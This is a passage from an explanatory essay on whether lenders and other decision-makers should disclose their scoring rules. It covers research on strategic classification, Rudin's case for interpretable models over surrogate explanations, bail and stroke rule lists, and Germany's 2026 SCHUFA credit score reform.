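Even if the bank keeps its rule secret, people can often work it out from the bank's decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit data to OpenSCHUFA, a project that tried to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's scoring system. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people's estimate of the rule is slightly wrong. It defines the *price of opacity* as the decision-maker's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. If the price is positive, publishing the rule would make the decisions more accurate.

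The bank in the earlier example set its limit at 35% because it expected applicants to hide some debt. Suppose it keeps the limit secret, and applicants come to believe that the limit is 37%.

| Real debts | What applicants do | Bank's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 35% | Nothing | Approves | Approve |
| 35% to 37% | Nothing, because they think they qualify | Rejects | Approve |
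| 37% to 40% | Reduce their recorded debts to 37% | Rejects | Approve |
| 40% to 42% | Reduce their recorded debts to 37% | Rejects | Reject |
| Over 42% | Nothing | Rejects | Reject |

Applicants are wrong about the limit by only two percentage points, but the bank wrongly rejects everyone in a band of five. Applicants between 37% and 42% also pay for transfers that don't help them. The bank would make no mistakes if it published its limit. Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on a large set of loan requests and found that the extra errors caused by secrecy could be quite large in practice. Secrecy could also disproportionately harm people with few social connections.

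This result assumes that the bank kept its rule secret after designing it for applicants who would know it. Secrecy can also reduce the bank's errors, when applicants' mistakes happen to cancel out the bank's.

Applicants who see a published surrogate are in a similar position, since they respond to an approximation of the model, but the bank knows which approximation they have. Ghalme and colleagues show that a decision-maker who can anticipate people's estimate of its rule faces a version of the ordinary strategic problem and can adjust the rule accordingly. Publishing a surrogate may therefore keep the bank's decisions more accurate than letting rumours circulate.

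*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who sees applicants one at a time and can revise the rule after each mistake. If the decision-maker hides the current rule, applicants aim at a weighted average of past ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. Compared with revealing the rule, hiding it can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, because applicants keep aiming at old rules for some time after the decision-maker has found a better one. In other situations, the multiplier is roughly the largest number of different records that people could alter to look the same.

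These are worst-case results, because Shao and colleagues let an adversary choose the applicants and decide which option they take when several look equally good. They also assume that past rules are public, that the decision-maker doesn't randomise, and that some available rule would classify everyone correctly once people had responded to it. The results prove that secrecy can backfire badly, but not that it usually does.

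A 2023 analysis by Wang and others, cited in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), found that disclosing an algorithm often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users.

### Revealing part of the rule

The bank could also announce several possible rules and commit to using one of them. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, compare this to an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both would pass either test. Those good at only one would have to improve at the other to be sure of passing, and may decide it isn't worth the effort.

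Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people are cautious and change their data only if the result would satisfy every rule on the list. The table shows how accurate their models were on artificial data after people had responded.

| What the decision-maker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores strategic behaviour when choosing the rule | 62.9% |
| Anticipates it and reveals the rule | 88.4% |
| Reveals two possible rules | 94.5% |
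| Reveals three possible rules | 99.2% |

The artificial data suited this method, because three straight-line conditions determined who deserved acceptance. A test on US census employment data, with simulated responses, gave more modest support. Accuracy rose as the permitted ambiguity increased, then levelled off. But when Hikri and Rosenfeld trained a model for full disclosure and made its description vague only afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than guessing. A bank therefore can't safely choose its model first and decide later how vaguely to describe it.

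More ambiguity doesn't always increase the social burden. If the decision-maker keeps the same rule, lengthening the list of possible rules can make it harder, but never easier, for people to be sure of acceptance. But when the decision-maker could choose a new rule to suit the longer list, the burden in one artificial test fell at first and then rose moderately as the list grew. Regulators might therefore aim for an intermediate amount of disclosure.

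It isn't clear whether these results apply to surrogates, because the real rule is always on the list in this framework, whereas a surrogate usually differs from the real model. Hikri and Rosenfeld leave open whether their approach would work for a company that shares a simpler proxy for a complex model.

### Why a bank might withhold advice

Advice given to one applicant can also spread to other applicants. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models a lender that can offer each rejected applicant a route to approval. The applicant can follow the advice and actually improve, or she can lie by copying the details of someone the lender would approve. Some people share online the details that got them approved or the advice they received. Advice is especially useful to liars because it describes someone who only just qualifies, and the nearest acceptable profile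 is usually the easiest to imitate.

Suppose an applicant would gain 1 from approval, but would lose 0.6 by improving or 0.8 by lying, that is, copying the nearest profile she knows about, so she improves. Then another applicant posts the advice he received. She would lose only 0.4 by copying his profile, so she lies instead. The lender gains when people improve and loses when they lie, so it may decide not to advise the second applicant at all, even though he would have followed the advice honestly.

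Chen and colleagues ran simulations with data on law students, incomes and credit. Each person with an approved profile or a piece of advice had a 70% chance of sharing it. As the system advised more of the people it had rejected, the share who improved generally fell and the share who lied rose. A lender that maximises its gains would therefore often withhold advice from most applicants. Withholding advice makes approval harder to reach, and the simulations showed gaps between groups defined by race, gender or age.

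Subsidies can change the lender's incentives. If a government programme paid half the cost of improving, the applicant in the example would pay 0.3, less than the 0.4 it would cost her to lie. In the simulations, almost everyone chose to improve as the subsidy approached the full cost. Large subsidies also narrowed the gaps between groups, but smaller ones sometimes widened them, because only people whose cost of improving was already low could benefit.

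The case for withholding advice depends on how easily people can lie. Chen and colleagues set the difficulty of improving and of lying at random instead of measuring it, and assumed the lender couldn't tell true reports from false ones. But real banks can check payslips and credit records. A bank that already verifies applicants' debts has less reason to hide the debt rule than one that relies on what they write on a form.

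Cofone and Strandburg argue that regulators and courts shouldn't accept claims about gaming without checking them, because secrecy can also hide bias and poor decisions. They would start with information that nobody can game, such as how often the system wrongly rejects people in each group. Large disparities between groups would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could try to rebut.

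They also recommend giving different information to different audiences. A bank worried about debt transfers could show its exact debt limit to a regulator and tell the public only that high debts and missed payments count against an applicant. Disclosing the missed-payments criterion carries little risk, because an applicant couldn't erase a missed payment from her record by moving a loan to a relative. In the EU, if the bank automatically rejected an applicant because of her debts, it would still have to tell her so.

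## Why not make the decision system itself simple?

If the bank used the debt rule to make its decisions, applicants wouldn't need a surrogate, because the rule they read would be the one that decided their applications. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should be made this way, and that explaining an opaque model with a second model prolongs a bad practice and can do serious harm.

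Rudin's main argument is that an explanation that isn't the model itself must be wrong somewhere. If it always matched the model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. For example, a bank with one of the exact copies of random forests described earlier could simply adopt the copy if it were small enough to read. An explanation that doesn't always match misleads some people, and they usually can't tell when this has happened to them. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time. She concludes that people can't trust such an explanation, and therefore can't trust the model it explains.

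That conclusion is too strong. A false model can still be useful, as Fleisher and Páez argue, and a bank can rerun its own model to check what a surrogate implies for one applicant. But the applicant can't run that check herself, so she has to trust the bank to do it.

Rudin also warns that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate a model that doesn't. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The bail surrogates that Lakkaraju and Bastani built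 had the opposite fault of hiding a model's use of race.

Complexity also causes practical problems. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model that needs three facts. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know about the omission. They would see it at once in a model they could read.

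On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had about the same error rates as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

This is the formula for building a surrogate, except that it counts disagreements with actual outcomes rather than with a target model. CORELS found the best rule list in under a minute.

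### Why accurate simple models often exist

Rudin argues that a simple model need not predict worse than a complex one, at least for data made up of meaningful features such as age, income and late payments. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. The team gained much more by reading the models to find faults in the data and correcting them.

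Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a general explanation. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. For a given set of data, the *Rashomon set* contains every model *f* that satisfies

error(*f*) ≤ lowest error of any model + θ

where θ is a small margin. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all the models under consideration that belong to this set.

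Suppose a bank considers 10,000 decision trees, 100 of which are short enough for an applicant to read. If 200 of the 10,000 are nearly as accurate as the best one, and short trees are as likely to be accurate as long ones, there is about an 87% chance that at least one accurate tree is short. If only two trees are nearly as accurate, the chance is about 2%.

Real short trees may be less likely to be accurate, so Semenova and colleagues don't rely on this kind of luck. Their proofs assume instead that models from the simple class can closely approximate models from the complex one, which won't be true of every problem. They also examined 52 public data sets. In all of them, as they allowed deeper trees or more complex formulas, the lowest error on the training data fell at first and then levelled off, after which the Rashomon ratio shrank.

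A bank can look for signs of a large Rashomon set without measuring it. If several standard methods predict about equally well, the set may well be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

Noise in the data also favours simple models. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on illnesses and layoffs that no application form could record. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), anyone who suspects such noise should expect simpler models to perform well, even without knowing how much there is.

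Complex patterns may also not last. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear model with a flexible one that has also learned a nonlinear pattern. Suppose self-employed applicants with medium-sized debts default 10 percentage points more often than a linear formula predicts, and a flexible model learns to add those 10 points. If the excess falls to 4 points the next year, the linear model is wrong by 4 points and the flexible one by 6.

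Lin and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the linear model has lower squared error than the flexible model when less than half of the nonlinear pattern carries over to the new conditions, and higher error when more than half does. A linear model is no safer than a flexible one when the relationship that changes is itself linear.

### A bail checklist and a stroke list

Two of Páez's three toy surrogates were trained on real outcomes, not on another model's outputs, so they support Rudin's position better than Páez's. One is the bail checklist in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017). They studied 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences in which a judge either released the defendant without bail or set bail. They trained a random forest with 64 features to predict who would fail to appear in court, and built a checklist that used only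 two features.

| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 25-year-old who has missed court once scores 12, so the court would set bail. At 26 she would score 10 and go free.

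The checklist performed almost identically to the forest on cases not used to build either one. Jung and colleagues estimate that this version would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the judges' 69%, while the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. These figures are partly guesswork because nobody knows how defendants would have behaved if the judge had decided differently. Judges may also have noticed things missing from the records. When Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve the odds of a missed court date, the estimates typically moved by only half a percentage point.

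Simplicity reduced performance more in a wider test on 22 public data sets. Checklists with at most five features had an average AUROC of 0.87, about the same as logistic regression with all the features, but random forests reached 0.92. This means the checklists ranked a random positive case below a random negative one 13% of the time, compared with 8% for the forests. Jung and colleagues consider this gap smaller than expected, but it might still matter to a hospital.

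They also offer a mathematical reason why simplifying often does limited damage. If simplification acts like random noise added to a full model's scores, and the scores follow bell curves, then

AUROC of simple model = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC of full model) / √(1 + γ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores among people with the same outcome. If the full model has an AUROC of 0.92 and γ is 0.5, the simple model's AUROC is 0.87. If the noise varies as much as the scores do (γ = 1), the simple model's AUROC is still 0.84.

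Páez's other example comes from *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015), which used the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Of these patients, 14% had a stroke within a year. From more than 4,000 possible factors, the method produced a list of seven lines. The first line covers patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side (a 59% risk of stroke), and the last covers patients not covered by any earlier line (9%).

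| Model | AUROC | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-line rule list | 0.756 | Yes |
| CHADS₂, a checklist that doctors already use | 0.721 | Yes |
| Standard decision tree (CART) | 0.704 | Yes |
| Random forest | 0.774 | No |
| Average of many rule lists | 0.775 | No |

The list's AUROC was only 0.018 lower than the forest's. But the ordinary tree did worse than the doctors' checklist, so a small model isn't necessarily accurate. Rudin accepts that building good readable models can take a lot of computation and expertise, but argues that mistaken decisions are worse.

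If the bail checklist predicts missed court dates as well as the forest, a court can use the checklist instead. But two equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. If each is right about 900 of 1,000 people, their predictions can differ for as many as 200 of them.

Those 200 people are a problem for Rudin's proposal because the choice between equally accurate, readable models determines who gets a loan, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Publishing the chosen model lets people see which one was chosen, but it doesn't justify choosing that model over the others.

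A readable model doesn't guarantee recourse either. The bail checklist uses age and missed court dates, the Florida rules use age, sex and past offences, and much of the stroke list concerns earlier strokes. People can see exactly why these models rate them as high-risk, but they can do little or nothing about it.

### Germany's SCHUFA score

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, recently offered consumers a simplified stand-in for its secret scores, and then introduced a simple score that companies use too. It says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population.

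The old scores were secret but not necessarily very complicated. The advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg describes the older method as logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability. COMPAS is also secret, but according to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it.

SCHUFA let consumers see a "basic score", which it calculated from its separate scores for different industries. SCHUFA says that it never gave this score to companies, so the score played no role in their decisions. Someone refused a phone contract could learn from her basic score only roughly what the phone company had seen.

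In 2022, SCHUFA disclosed which factors it used but kept the formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation (Basic Thinking, 2022). That October it released an online simulator. According to SCHUFA, users answered seven questions, one for each of the most important factors, and received a rough credit rating. They could then change an answer, for example about moving house or instalment loans, and see whether the rating changed.

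This is close to what Páez has in mind, since the simulator covered everyone, used familiar features and answered what-if questions. But users couldn't read its rules, only try out different answers. SCHUFA's guide also doesn't state how often the simulator's rating was right. The only available figure is second-hand, from Particle.news' *Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access*, an aggregator's summary, which reports that the simulator matched a person's real rating class roughly 60% of the time.

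If that is correct, about two in five users got the wrong class. Some errors may have come from users' answers, because the simulator relied on what people typed rather than on SCHUFA's records. It is also unclear how much better 60% is than always naming the most common class.

SCHUFA introduced its new score on 17 March 2026. Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that consumers can calculate it themselves. The score is the sum of the points for twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. The old system used around 100 criteria, according to Hesse (2026) in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time.

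Requests by companies for a person's credit data also count for less in the new score. They make up about 20% of it, compared with 40% of the old bank score, and SCHUFA now counts several requests within 28 days as one. Shopping around for a loan should therefore lower a person's score less than before.

The reform could be a good test of whether simplicity reduces accuracy if SCHUFA published how well the old and new scores predict defaults among the same people. Its introduction to the new score doesn't include this comparison. SCHUFA says it made the change because consumers behave differently now and want more transparency and control over their data.

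### What consumers still couldn't see

SCHUFA designed the new score for banks, phone companies and shops. But a consumer who has calculated her score still doesn't know whether she will get a loan. Each company makes its own decision, and SCHUFA says it can't tell people what score they need. A bank may add data on income and occupation that SCHUFA doesn't hold, and more and more companies use their own scoring systems. The simple model is therefore only one input to a decision process that may still be opaque.

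It is also not SCHUFA's only score. heise online's *NextGen Scoring* had reported a plan to replace well over 50 scores with one, but in September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA still had other models, some of them more complex. Hesse mentions a separate score for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA rejects the charge of being less transparent than it claims.

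Consumers' complaints suggest that people can add up the points and still not understand the score. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that people brought to the federation's advice centres between March and May 2026. The centres selected striking cases, so the analysis shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Some people's ratings fell when the new score arrived, although their finances hadn't changed. One man said he had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but he scored 695. Another complained that consumers couldn't see which factors had caused a change or how to improve their score. Publishing the new formula isn't enough to explain why ratings fell between the two systems. SCHUFA would have to disclose the old formula as well.

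Others knew which criteria had counted against them but couldn't see why. People lost points for moving house, switching to a cheaper provider or not having had a credit card for long. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. People who move frequently may default more, but a scorecard shows only how many points they lose for moving. A 22-year-old objected that ordinary facts about being young counted as risks in the score.

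According to vzbv, some consumers felt forced to plan their contracts around the score. This matters for Rudin's answer to the worry about gaming. She argues that if people can game a model, its designers probably built it badly, and that raising a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. A customer who stays with an expensive bank to protect her score doesn't become more creditworthy, and the higher fees leave her with less money to repay a loan. Transparency helps here because people can identify the criterion and argue about it, which was much harder when the formula was secret.

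### Where surrogates still have a role

Rudin has not come across a high-stakes problem that needs a fully opaque model, though she accepts that some may exist. Her case is strongest for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns. Jung and colleagues left out image recognition and tested only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the same features.

Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Where they haven't, a surrogate can still reveal faults. She describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine. In her view, even an explanation model would have exposed this. An analyst could look for such problems by fitting a small tree to the network's diagnoses, using familiar facts such as the hospital, the machine and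 the patient's age. The network may not receive those facts directly, so the tree would summarise its predictions without explaining how the network works.

Trade secrets are another reason to use surrogates, because an outsider can build one from inputs and outputs alone. Rudin would rather change the law. She suggests banning opaque models from high-stakes uses wherever a readable one performs equally well, or at least requiring companies to report how accurate readable models are. She admits that companies currently profit from secrecy, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they release to the public. Without such changes, journalists and researchers may have nothing better than a surrogate, and ProPublica's experience with COMPAS shows that they should interpret it cautiously.

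Replacing a model also doesn't explain the decisions it has already made. ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026) reported that in October 2026, seven months after SCHUFA introduced its new score, Germany's Federal Court of Justice was still examining how much SCHUFA had to tell people about its calculations. Someone refused a loan in 2024 needs to know about the score the lender used then, and the new score's twelve criteria don't explain it. A surrogate of the old model could help, provided SCHUFA checked it against her case.

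A surrogate can even help an organisation decide whether to replace a model. It can be wrong about an outcome only if the target is wrong or the two disagree, so

surrogate's accuracy ≥ target's accuracy − (1 − fidelity)

The bank's model is 90% accurate, and the 20-rule list matches 95.2% of its decisions. The list must therefore be at least 85.2% accurate. If the bank considers that close enough, it could use the list to make its decisions, though it would probably do better to fit a new list to its repayment records.

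Even a simple scorecard can be too detailed for some people. A caller with five minutes with a debt adviser doesn't want to go through twelve criteria and the points for each. The adviser could tell her that recent requests for credit and new contracts lower her score. That summary is a very crude surrogate for a model that is already public. Because the formula is public, the adviser can recalculate the caller's score with one request fewer before recommending anything, which nobody outside SCHUFA could do with its old formula.
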